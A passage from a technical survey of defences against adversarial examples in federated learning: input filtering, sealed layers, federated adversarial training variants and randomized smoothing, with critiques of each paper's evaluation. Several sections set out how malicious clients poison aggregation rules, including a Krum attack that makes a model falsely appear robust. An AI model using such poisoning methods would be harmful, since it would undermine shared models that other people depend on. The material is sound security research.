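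The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. An average of three perturbations is usually smaller than any one of them, because the parts that disagree cancel out, so the colluders did not use their whole perturbation budget. A better attack would search for one perturbation that uses the whole budget and raises the loss under many possible weightings of the components. A single malicious client could do this, since it already holds all three components. The experiment doesn't show how well pFedDef would resist this attack.

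Nguyen and colleagues observed in June 2026 that few papers try to strengthen evasion attacks on federated models. This matters a lot for personalised defences, because their published robustness is only as reliable as the attacks researchers have tried.

### Filtering the input and sealing the first layers

Xiong and colleagues propose a defence that works on the image before the model classifies it. A singular value decomposition splits the image, treated as a matrix, into a sum of simple patterns, each with a number that gives its strength:

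$$x = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad x_{\text{filtered}} = U(\Sigma \odot M)V^{\top}$$

The mask $M$ multiplies the strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and the model receives the reassembled image. The client learns the mask together with the model's parameters, weighting clean and adversarial examples equally, so that the mask can weaken patterns that attackers exploit. Only the mask's diagonal has any effect, which leaves 32 adjustable numbers for each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image.

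They compared this with federated adversarial training under four transfer attacks. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, robust accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points with VGG11, an older and simpler network, and by 2 to 4 points with the larger WideResNet-28-10. The gains were larger on uneven CIFAR-10 data. Under one of the attacks, VGG11's robust accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6%. Under the same attack, WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 47.5% to 56.7%, and its clean accuracy also rose, from 74.5% to 77.5%. On uneven SVHN data, the gains were only 1 to 3 points, and more than 60% of the attacked images still fooled the defended models.

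Most of the protection comes from adversarial training, which raises accuracy from below 1%, and the mask adds a little. Xiong and colleagues do not report a test in which the attacker optimises its perturbation through the victim's mask. This would be a natural adaptive attack, because the mask has so few numbers to learn or guess.

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, leave the copies identical but make them harder to use for designing attacks. In their example, an attacker copies a jointly trained model out of its device's memory, uses it to design stickers and puts them on road signs, which other vehicles with the same model then misread. Their defence, Pelta, keeps the first layers of the model in a secure area of the processor that the device's owner cannot read. To compute a gradient with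 respect to the input, an attacker has to work back through every layer, which is no longer possible when the first layers are hidden. Hiding a few layers takes less than 16 megabytes, which fits in the secure memory of common mobile processors, but the whole model would not fit.

In Pelta's simulation on CIFAR-10, a large vision transformer under projected gradient descent still correctly classified 1.2% of 1,000 images it had initially got right without the shield, and 99.2% with it. Against a version of the attack that adapts its step size, the shielded transformer scored 90.6%, but a smaller shielded network, ResNet-56, scored only 57.1%. Pelta reports a clean accuracy of 99.4% for the vision transformer, although Nguyen and colleagues criticise it for omitting clean accuracy. The shield should not affect the model's answers, since it hides intermediate values without changing them.

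The more serious concern is that the attacker in these tests filled the gap in the gradient with a randomly initialised operation, while a determined attacker would train a stand-in for the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that such an attacker has little time and no prior knowledge of the first layers. However, Qi and colleagues note that the original parameters of many pre-trained models are public, and light fine-tuning may leave the first layers close to them. The shield also does not protect against black-box attacks, as Queyrut and colleagues say. A client that trains a surrogate on its own data, as in Li, Gao and Wang's experiments, does not need the hidden layers.

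## Adversarial training carried out across clients

Federated adversarial training makes the shared model itself harder to fool, whereas sealed layers and input filters leave it easy to fool once an attacker gets past them. Each client uses its own data to create adversarial examples against the current model and then trains on them, so neither the data nor the examples have to leave the client. The clients end up with an ordinary model, so prediction works as before.

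### One round and its cost

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, set out the algorithm in a general form. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta^t$ to the clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of its own examples and perturbs them by projected gradient descent, using its own copy of the model to compute the gradients.
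3. The client updates its copy on the perturbed batch. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has gone through its data $E$ times.
4. The client sends its new parameters $\theta_k^t$ to the server.
5. The server averages the parameters, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples $|D_k|$:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{|D_k|}{|D|}\,\theta_k^t$$

Only step 2 differs from ordinary federated averaging, but it accounts for most of the computation. Each attack step, like each training step, takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Ten attack steps and one training step therefore take eleven forward-backward pairs, where ordinary training takes one. If a client perturbs only a share $q$ of its examples and uses $T$ attack steps, the factor is $qT + 1$, so perturbing half the examples with 40 steps takes 21 times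 as much computation as ordinary training. The true factor is somewhat lower if the software skips the parameter gradients during the attack, which uses only the input gradient.

Adversarial training can also take more rounds. In a test with five clients and uneven data, Shah and colleagues found that plain federated averaging converged within 300 rounds and the adversarial version after about 800. With eleven times as much computation per round, each client therefore did about 29 times as much computation in total and exchanged 2.7 times as many messages with the server.

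The one-step fast gradient sign method would reduce the factor of eleven to two, but it produces weaker training examples. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025), central training on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent examples gave 47% accuracy against a one-step attack, compared with only 27% after training on one-step examples.

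Some devices lack the resources for even the less demanding version. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hong and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to spread robustness from clients with the resources for adversarial training to clients without them.

### The first experiments

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) began with favourable conditions. They divided each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round and perturbed half of each batch. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of central adversarial training.

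| Dataset | Budget | Central: clean | Central: robust | Federated: clean | Federated: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2 | 92.8 | 99.1 | 90.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.3 | 80.4 | 88.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.2 | 38.6 | 70.3 | 35.6 |

Zizzo and colleagues call the losses modest, which is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10. But on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the federated model lost 11 points of robust accuracy while its clean accuracy hardly changed, so a group that monitored only clean accuracy would not have noticed the loss.

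The next experiment used handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 people, each of whom acted as a client, with three clients per round. Training did not converge when clients followed the usual practice of perturbing half or all of their examples. It worked when they perturbed 10% of their examples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300. The final model had a clean accuracy of 72.3% and a robust accuracy of 33.7%, compared with 82.1% and 37.2% for central adversarial training. Plain federated averaging had a clean accuracy of 82.6% and a robust accuracy of zero.

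Zizzo and colleagues caution that finding such a schedule takes many trial runs, which a real training group may be unable to carry out because nobody has access to all the data. They also report that the robust accuracies of all their models on this dataset fell by 10 to 20% when the attacker took 100 steps from each of 40 random starting points, a larger drop than they expected or could explain.

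### Why uneven data reduce robustness

Shah and colleagues separated the effect of uneven data from that of federated training itself. They used CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, and divided the data among five clients so that each held most of the examples from its own group of classes. On CIFAR-10, each client held 92% of the images in each of two classes and 2% in each of the other eight. Every client went through its data once per round.

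| Dataset and network | Plain training, clean: even data | Uneven | Adversarial training, clean: even data | Uneven | Adversarial training, robust: even data | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 87 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 67 | 42 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 90 | 86 | 75 | 68.5 | 44 | 36 |
| EMNIST, small network | 86.5 | 82.5 | 84 | 84 | 72 | 58 |

With even data, federated adversarial training matched the robust accuracy of central training on all three networks. Uneven data lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 14 points. It lowered clean accuracy by 7.5, 6.5 and 0 points in adversarial training, and by 8.5, 4 and 4 points in plain training. These figures do not support Shah and colleagues' claim that uneven data hurt clean accuracy much more in adversarial training than in plain training. The extra damage was to robust accuracy, which fell by 14 to 19% of its value,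 compared with 4 to 10% for clean accuracy in plain training.

The likely cause is step 2 of the algorithm. In ordinary training, the clients' data differ but stay fixed. In adversarial training, each client also uses its own model to create training examples, so a model that has moved away from the others produces examples that may move it further away. Suppose nearly all of one client's photographs show cats and dogs. Its model soon gives little weight to other classes, so the easiest way to raise its loss on a cat is to make the cat look like a dog. The model learns to resist that change but learns little about cats altered to look like ships. A client with ships and lorries trains an equally one-sided model, and the average of the two models may resist neither attack well.

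Two measurements support this account. Shah and colleagues found that the internal representations of different clients' models were less alike after adversarial training than after plain training, especially in the layers near the output. Zhu and colleagues found that client drift, the distance $\lVert\theta_k - \theta_s\rVert$ between a client's parameters and the averaged ones, grew as the clients used stronger attacks in training.

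Long local training makes the drift worse. When clients made 5 or 20 passes over their data per round, the shared model quickly approached the accuracy that one pass per round reached after 800 rounds, but its robust accuracy later fell. After 50 rounds with five clients, Network-in-Network had a robust accuracy of 27.8% with 20 passes per round and 24.5% with 50 passes. Shah and colleagues cite earlier findings that the adversarial examples made late in training matter most to the final model. Long local training would leave those examples highly specific to each client.

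### Remedies from 2021 to 2023

Shah and colleagues' own remedy, FedDynAT, starts with long local training, for speed, and shortens it as training goes on. The number of passes in round $t$ is

$$E_t = \Big[E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}\Big]$$

With $E_0 = 50$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $F = 5$, clients make 50 passes through their data in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. FedDynAT also adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages a client from changing parameters that mattered to the other clients.

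With five clients and a limit of 50 rounds, FedDynAT raised robust accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data from 27.8% to 35.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.6%. Most of the gain came from the schedule, which reached 34.8% robust accuracy without the penalty. There was no gain with two clients. Shah and colleagues compared FedDynAT with federated adversarial training that used 1, 5 or 20 passes per round, whichever gave the best clean accuracy. The gain might have been smaller if they had chosen the baseline for robust accuracy.

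After 100 rounds, FedDynAT reached 66.8% clean and 35.9% robust accuracy, almost exactly what ordinary federated adversarial training with one pass per round achieved in 800. It used an eighth as many rounds, but its clients uploaded about a quarter as much data in total, because the penalty requires each client to send a second vector as long as its parameters.

*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduces EFAT, which makes the adversarial examples each client trains on less one-sided. The server gives each client part of a labelled public dataset. Each client perturbs its public images against its own model and exchanges the results with the other clients, so every client trains on perturbations from several models. On CIFAR-10 data divided unevenly among clients, EFAT raised accuracy under attack to 68.3%, from 60.4% when clients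 used only their own adversarial examples. Clean accuracy stayed at about 73%.

These accuracies are high because the attack was weak. The attackers crafted their inputs on separate models and relied on transfer, since Luo and colleagues assume that an attacker does not normally know the parameters. A fellow client does know them, so the results apply only to outsiders. Some of the benefit comes from the additional data. In a test with five digit image datasets, four acted as clients and an attacker trained a model on the fifth. When the fifth contained synthetic digits, clients with only their own adversarial examples were 61.8% accurate. Sharing public images without adversarial training on them raised this to 78.1%, and full EFAT raised it to 85.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on exchanging perturbations.

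SFAT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, leaves local training unchanged and alters the averaging. The server gives extra weight to the clients whose adversarial training loss is smallest. Let $L_k$ be client $k$'s loss on its adversarial examples, $N_k/N$ its share of the data, and $A$ a group of at most half of the clients, those for which $\frac{N_k}{N}L_k$ is smallest. Then, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

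$$\sum_{k}\frac{N_k}{N}L_k \;\ge\; (1+\alpha)\sum_{k\in A}\frac{N_k}{N}L_k + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k\notin A}\frac{N_k}{N}L_k$$

because the clients in $A$ contribute no more to the total loss than the rest do. SFAT minimises the right-hand side, a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and so relaxes the inner maximisation of adversarial training. The change in weights is small. With five equal clients and $\alpha = 1/11$, the client with the smallest loss counts for 23% of the average instead of 20%, and each of the others for about 19%.

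SFAT gives more weight to the clients for which the task is easiest. Zhu and colleagues also tried the opposite weighting, and it lowered robust accuracy. SFAT's weighting reduced clean accuracy when applied to plain federated training, which suggests that it counteracts something specific to adversarial training. In one run that Zhu and colleagues traced, the favoured client changed from round to round, so no single client dominated. Their convergence theorem for the federated setting assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters. This does not hold for neural networks, so the support for SFAT comes from the experiments.

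On CIFAR-10 data split unevenly across clients, SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4% and robust accuracy against 20 steps of projected gradient descent from 32.6% to 37.1%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger test, robust accuracy rose from 29.2% to 31.7%, a gain of 2.5 points compared with 4.5 against projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, the gain against AutoAttack was only 0.2 points.

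DBFAT, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, changes the loss that each client minimises:

$$\rho\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\mathrm{loc}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\,y\big) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\mathrm{loc}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\,\|\,f_{\mathrm{glo}}(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the adversarial example, multiplied by a weight $\rho$. The second term measures how far the local model's output on the adversarial example is from the shared model's output on the original image. It resembles TRADES, an adversarial training method that compares a single model's outputs on the two images. Here the reference output comes from the shared model, which pulls the clients' models towards a common answer.

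The weight is meant to emphasise images close to the decision boundary, which the attack can push across in few steps. If image $i$ in a batch needs $d_i$ steps, its weight is $\rho_i = 1 - d_i/\sum_j d_j$. As printed, the formula gives all images nearly the same weight. In a batch of 64 that need five steps on average, the sum is 320, so an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that needs ten gets 0.969. Yet in Zhang, Li and colleagues' own test, removing the weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9 points. Their code may scale the weights differently.

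On uneven CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, DBFAT reached 52.2% clean accuracy and 21.2% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. The best competing method, AVMixup, a form of adversarial training with softened labels, reached 48.2% and 19.4%.

### Work since 2025

Recent methods keep the same basic round but change other parts of the training process. Dang and colleagues tested the extreme case in which each client has images of only one class. The shared model's clean accuracy was 11%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When every client also received 500 images of each class from a shared pool, clean accuracy rose to 67%.

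The shared data made up over half of every client's training data, although Dang and colleagues describe it as a small portion. Each of the ten clients received 5,000 shared images and could have had at most 4,500 of its own, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Organisations that could share data on this scale would have less need for federated learning.

Dang and colleagues also compare their method with CalFAT, a 2022 method that calibrates models for clients with uneven class mixes. Their method's clean accuracy was 68.5%, against 64.7% for CalFAT. Its robust accuracy was 50.2%, which they report as a 43.3% improvement, implying about 35% for CalFAT. The shared images remove much of the unevenness that CalFAT is meant to handle, so the comparison reflects the value of the data more than the training methods.

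The robustness figures should be read with caution. Before measuring robust accuracy, Dang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images, about three times the attack's budget of 0.031. The noise can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation, but an attacker who expected it could search for one that works on average over many noisy copies of an image. Some figures are also hard to interpret. With ten clients and even data, the model was 66% accurate on clean images, 52% accurate under a one-step attack and 77% accurate under projected gradient descent. An attack should not raise accuracy by eleven points, so the last figure probably counts only images the model had classified correctly before the attack.

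*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) applies federated adversarial training to brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. An attacker who slightly alters the signals could cause a wrong clinical decision. Each client holds one person's recordings, and the model is always tested on a person whose data was not used in training. SAFE uses one-step attacks to limit the clients' computation. During training, it also perturbs the model's weights in the direction that raises the loss, which is meant to make the model less sensitive to small changes. Perturbing the weights takes one more gradient computation, so a client does about three times as much computation as in ordinary training.

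SAFE's other component deals with differences between people. Normalisation layers rescale the values passing through a network by their mean and spread. In SAFE, each client keeps its own normalisation layers during training, and the finished model recomputes the mean and spread from each batch of a new user's signals. The table shows how each component affects accuracy, in per cent, on recordings of ten people who imagined six kinds of movement. Guessing would give an accuracy of 16.7%.

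| Training | Clean | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| With adversarial training | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| With local normalisation | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
| With both | 40.7 | 25.0 | 40.1 |
| With both and weight perturbation | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points. Adding local normalisation reduced that loss to 1.6 points and improved robustness. This agrees with the earlier evidence that differences between clients account for much of the accuracy loss in federated adversarial training. The full method's 27.8% is still not far above guessing.

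Jia and colleagues emphasise that SAFE loses almost no accuracy under black-box attacks, which they consider more realistic than white-box attacks. But a model with local normalisation and no adversarial training also lost almost no accuracy under black-box attacks, while white-box attacks reduced its accuracy to below chance. The black-box results therefore show little about robustness. One possible reason is that these attacks compare a model's outputs for many slightly different inputs, and a model that recomputes its normalisation for each batch may give different outputs for the same input when the rest of the batch changes.

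Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, study the mathematics of the problem. Some federated methods for min-max problems keep a single worst-case variable and average it across clients. In adversarial training that makes little sense, because the worst case is a perturbation of one client's own inputs. They give each client $i$ its own perturbation $\delta_i$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}_i$:

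$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}_i} L_i(\theta,\delta_i)$$

Since $\delta_i$ appears only in client $i$'s loss, the maximisation splits into $n$ separate problems, and the clients need to agree only on the model. This formally justifies letting clients craft their examples locally.

Unlike in the usual round, each client in their algorithm keeps its perturbation and improves it by one step each time it updates the model. Under one of the two sets of assumptions they consider, the randomness of sampled data leaves an error that no choice of step size removes. To remove it, each client corrects its sampled gradients with a full gradient computed at a stored snapshot of the model. The proofs require the loss to be concave in the perturbation or to meet a related condition, which is not guaranteed for deep networks. The proofs also address only whether training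 converges, and training can converge to a model that is not very robust.

Yashwanth and colleagues also experiment with adversarial training for language tasks. Their theory requires the allowed perturbations to form a convex set, so that anything halfway between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Small changes to the vectors that represent words can meet this condition, but there is no sentence halfway between two wordings. Robustness to such vector changes therefore does not show that a jointly trained language model would withstand adversarial prompts, which consist of actual words. Showing that would require a test in which the attacker searches over wordings.

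### When a client poisons the training

A malicious client can use adversarial training to make the finished model easier to evade. Zizzo and colleagues tested this against three robust aggregation rules: Krum, which selects the one update closest to its neighbours; the trimmed mean, which averages only values near the median; and Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean. They used 51 clients and let the attacker control the maximum number each rule is supposed to tolerate, 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean and 12 for Bulyan.

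The malicious clients attack the trimmed mean and Bulyan by sending false values that lie within the normal spread of honest updates. If the honest values for some parameter have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the attackers might all send 0.07, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Some honest values lie further from the mean, so the rule keeps the false values and discards honest ones. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the attack reduced clean accuracy from 99.0% to 94.0% and robust accuracy from 92.8% to 46.2%. The 46.2% was a peak, and robust accuracy soon fell as training continued. Bulyan kept a robust accuracy of 79.0%.

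The attack on Krum is more deceptive because it produces a model that seems robust. Krum adopts a single client's update, so the attacker can plant weights of its choice if they resemble the honest ones closely enough. To keep them close, the attacker retrains only the layer with the fewest weights. During this training, it divides the model's output scores by 100, and the model learns to compensate by producing very large scores. In normal use the scores are not divided, so two classes' scores might differ by 300, which gives the less likely class a probability of about $10^{-130}$. At ordinary computer precision, both this probability and the gradient round to zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

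A server that tested the poisoned MNIST model with projected gradient descent would measure a robust accuracy of 82.0%, slightly higher than for an honest model under Krum. An attacker who scales the scores back down before computing the gradient reduces this accuracy to 0.3%, and even examples transferred from another model reduce it to 12.6%. The one visible sign of the poisoning is a drop in clean accuracy from 97.4% to 88.4%, but a group without an honest model for comparison might attribute this to adversarial training, which normally lowers clean accuracy.

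Some remedies for uneven data could give a malicious client more ways to do harm. In SFAT, clients report their own losses, so a client could claim a very small loss in every round to gain weight. With the settings above, its weight would rise by only three percentage points. EFAT is more exposed because clients train directly on images that other clients send them, and a malicious client could send harmful ones.

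### How far the robustness figures can be compared

The poisoned model shows why robust accuracy measured with projected gradient descent alone is weak evidence of robustness. AutoAttack is a better test. As Jia and colleagues describe it, it combines two versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square attack, which randomly changes square patches of the input and keeps the changes that help the attack succeed. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a poor choice of settings can't weaken the test. The Square attack also needs no gradients, so it can find a model's weaknesses even when the model's gradients are useless to an attacker.

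AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, whereas NIST asks for attacks designed for the particular defence. The difference may not matter much for ordinary federated adversarial training, which adds nothing at prediction time for an attacker to get around. It matters more for Dang and colleagues' added noise and SAFE's normalisation, which both affect how the finished model processes an input.

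An attack with many steps should normally do more damage than an attack with one. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, DBFAT's robust accuracy was 27.0% under both a one-step attack and a 20-step attack, which suggests that the 20-step attack was not working properly. The 21.2% under AutoAttack is more credible.

Comparing figures from different papers is risky even when the attacks match. Three of the papers report results for standard federated adversarial training on uneven CIFAR-10 data with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Shah and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 36%, Zhu and colleagues 33%, and Zhang, Li and colleagues 13%. Their networks, numbers of clients and ways of dividing the data differed. The 23-point spread is far larger than the improvement that FedDynAT, EFAT or SFAT achieved over its own baseline.

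Results can even disagree within one paper. Zhang, Li and colleagues give standard adversarial training a clean accuracy of 15.3% on uneven data in their main comparison with DBFAT, but 46.8% in another table, where its average robust accuracy over four attacks is 26.8%. DBFAT's clean accuracy is far above the first figure but only about five points above the second, and its average over the same four attacks, about 25%, is no better than the baseline's.

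The table below lists results on uneven CIFAR-10 data, in per cent, with the baseline before the arrow and the remedy after it. Each row compares results from a single paper, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods against each other.

| Method | Source | Baseline | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDynAT | Shah and colleagues | Fixed number of local passes | 67.1 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 35.3 | Projected gradient descent, 10 steps |
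| EFAT | Luo and colleagues | Clients' own adversarial examples | 73.0 → 73.5 | 60.4 → 68.3 | Transfer from another model, 20 steps |
| SFAT | Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary averaging | 58.1 → 63.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 | AutoAttack |
| DBFAT | Zhang, Li and colleagues | AVMixup | 48.2 → 52.2 | 19.4 → 21.2 | AutoAttack |

EFAT's figures are the highest because its attackers had no access to the model. In the other three rows, the attacker has the model's parameters, as any client would, and even the best of these models misclassifies about two-thirds of attacked images.

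## Guarantees from random noise at prediction time

Robust accuracy depends on the attacks that experimenters tried, and a better attack may lower it. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every alteration up to a certain size, including those from attacks not yet invented. The device that runs the model makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can alter the input without changing that class.

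### From a vote to a radius

Let $f$ be an ordinary trained classifier, and let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each value of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big)$$

Suppose that $f$ assigns noisy copies of $x$ to the top class with a probability of at least $p_A$, where $p_A$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every altered input $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

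$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.90. With noise of 0.25 and a probability of 0.90, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. This formula assumes that the model assigns all the remaining copies to one other class. If they are spread over several classes, a more general formula gives a larger radius.

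The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud, and altering the input by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud. Among all classifiers that assign at least 90% of the original cloud to the top class, the shift lowers that class's share most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. The top class then keeps a share of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, an alteration of length 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68% at worst, and the length must reach 0.32 before the share can fall to 50%, where the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about $f$ than these probabilities.

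Smoothing a linear model changes none of its answers and only measures how vulnerable it is. In the linear loan model with 100 weights of ±0.1, an application that scores −0.3 lies 0.3 from the decision boundary. With noise of 0.25, the score stays negative in 88% of copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.30, equal to that distance. The attack that shifted every feature by 0.05 has a length of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so it lies outside the radius and still succeeds. Smoothing can make a neural network more robust because the network's boundary is irregular. An adversarial example that depends on one small irregularity loses its effect under large random noise.

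### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the device estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% risk that the certified radius was wrong. Using fewer copies lowers the bound. If 93% of the copies get the top class, the bound is about 0.90 with 1,000 copies, which gives the radius of 0.32 above, but only about 0.82 with 100 copies, which reduces the radius to 0.22.

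A device that needs only an answer, without a radius, can use a smaller sample. It then abstains if the top class does not lead the runner-up clearly enough. In the table below, the radius is the largest the device could certify with noise of 0.25 if it classified every copy the same way. The abstention rates are those Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet photographs at the same noise level. The last column assumes a phone that takes 10 milliseconds to classify one copy.

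| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius | Abstentions on ImageNet | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 12% | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 4% | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1% | 100 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | not reported | 17 minutes |

An attacker can also try to make the device abstain. Moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius can make the vote nearly even, so that the device usually declines to answer. The guarantee protects against wrong answers but not against abstentions, which may still cause problems, for example when a car needs to identify a road sign.

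### Why knowing the weights does not break the guarantee

The theorem holds whatever the attacker knows. A fellow client can use its own copy of the model to find and attack inputs with small radii. But if an input has a certified radius of 0.32, even a white-box search cannot find an alteration of length 0.2 that changes the smoothed answer. The method is therefore well suited to horizontal federated learning, where every client has the weights. Sealed layers and personalised copies, by contrast, protect a client only while others lack some of its parameters.

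The device has to keep its noise unpredictable, which it can do by drawing fresh noise for each query. The sampling procedure's error rate is an average over random draws, so an attacker who knew which 100 noise patterns the device was about to use could design an alteration specifically for those patterns.

The trick that made a poisoned model under Krum look robust also can't inflate the certificate, because the certificate relies on counts of predicted classes and not on gradients. But the theorem holds no matter how the clients trained $f$, so a poisoned model can still have a certified radius around a wrong answer.

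### The price in accuracy and computation

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Abstentions count as failures. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Accuracy on clean inputs | Certified accuracy of the same model | Noise level |
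|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy on clean inputs falls. A group has to choose the noise level before training because the model must learn to classify images with that much noise.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph, and 15 seconds to certify one small CIFAR-10 image. A prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, because the card processes many copies at once. A phone or battery-powered sensor has far less capacity and must repeat the computation for every query. Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation, but the clients do it once, during training. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*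 (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. Researchers are still looking for faster certificates, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

One way to save time is to use very few noisy copies per prediction and test the resulting vote by attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a network intrusion detector this way, with 20 copies per prediction. The share of inputs that withstood the attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy. Part of that gap arises because the attack test covered only inputs that the model had already classified correctly, whereas certified accuracy counts every error and abstention as a failure. The attack was also fairly weak because it was transferred from a different kind of model. The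 test may therefore overstate the robustness of the 20-copy vote.

### Training a shared model to cope with noise

A network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy ones badly, which makes the vote worthless. In principle, a federated system can easily fix this by having each client add noise to its own training examples while the server averages the models as usual.

In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021) combined randomized smoothing with adversarial training. In their method, Fed-SmoothAdv, a client looks for a small change to an image that misleads the smoothed model, which it approximates by averaging over a few noisy copies of the image. It then adds noise to the altered image and trains on the result. They simulated 1,000 devices training AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 for 150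 rounds, with 100 devices in each round. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with central training by the same method, and it hardly changed when half of each device's images came from a single class.

That second result is surprising, given how much uneven data reduced robustness in ordinary federated adversarial training. The set-up may explain it. Each of the 1,000 devices held 500 images, or 500,000 in total, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so many images must have been on more than one device. An average over 100 devices would also have covered all the classes in every round. The split was much milder than the one Shah and colleagues used, in which nearly all of each client's images came from two classes.

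It is also unclear how much the adversarial part of Fed-SmoothAdv contributes. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training without noise gave hardly better certified accuracy than standard training, so a group that has already hardened its model in the ordinary way cannot just add smoothing afterwards. But they did not test noise without adversarial training. They did compare two ways of computing the alteration. One works back through the network to get the gradient, and the other estimates it from the model's outputs on noisy copies:

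$$\nabla_x [G(x)]_y \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\delta_i}{\sigma^2}\,\big[F(x+\delta_i)\big]_y$$

Here $F$ gives the network's class probabilities, $G$ is their average under noise, and $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ are the noise patterns. The second method made training two to three times faster with almost the same certified accuracy, but the experiments used only two noise patterns per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an estimate from two random patterns points in a nearly random direction. If nearly random alterations work as well as properly computed ones, most of the benefit probably comes from the noise. A group could first try training with noise alone, which takes less computation.

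### When personalisation helps

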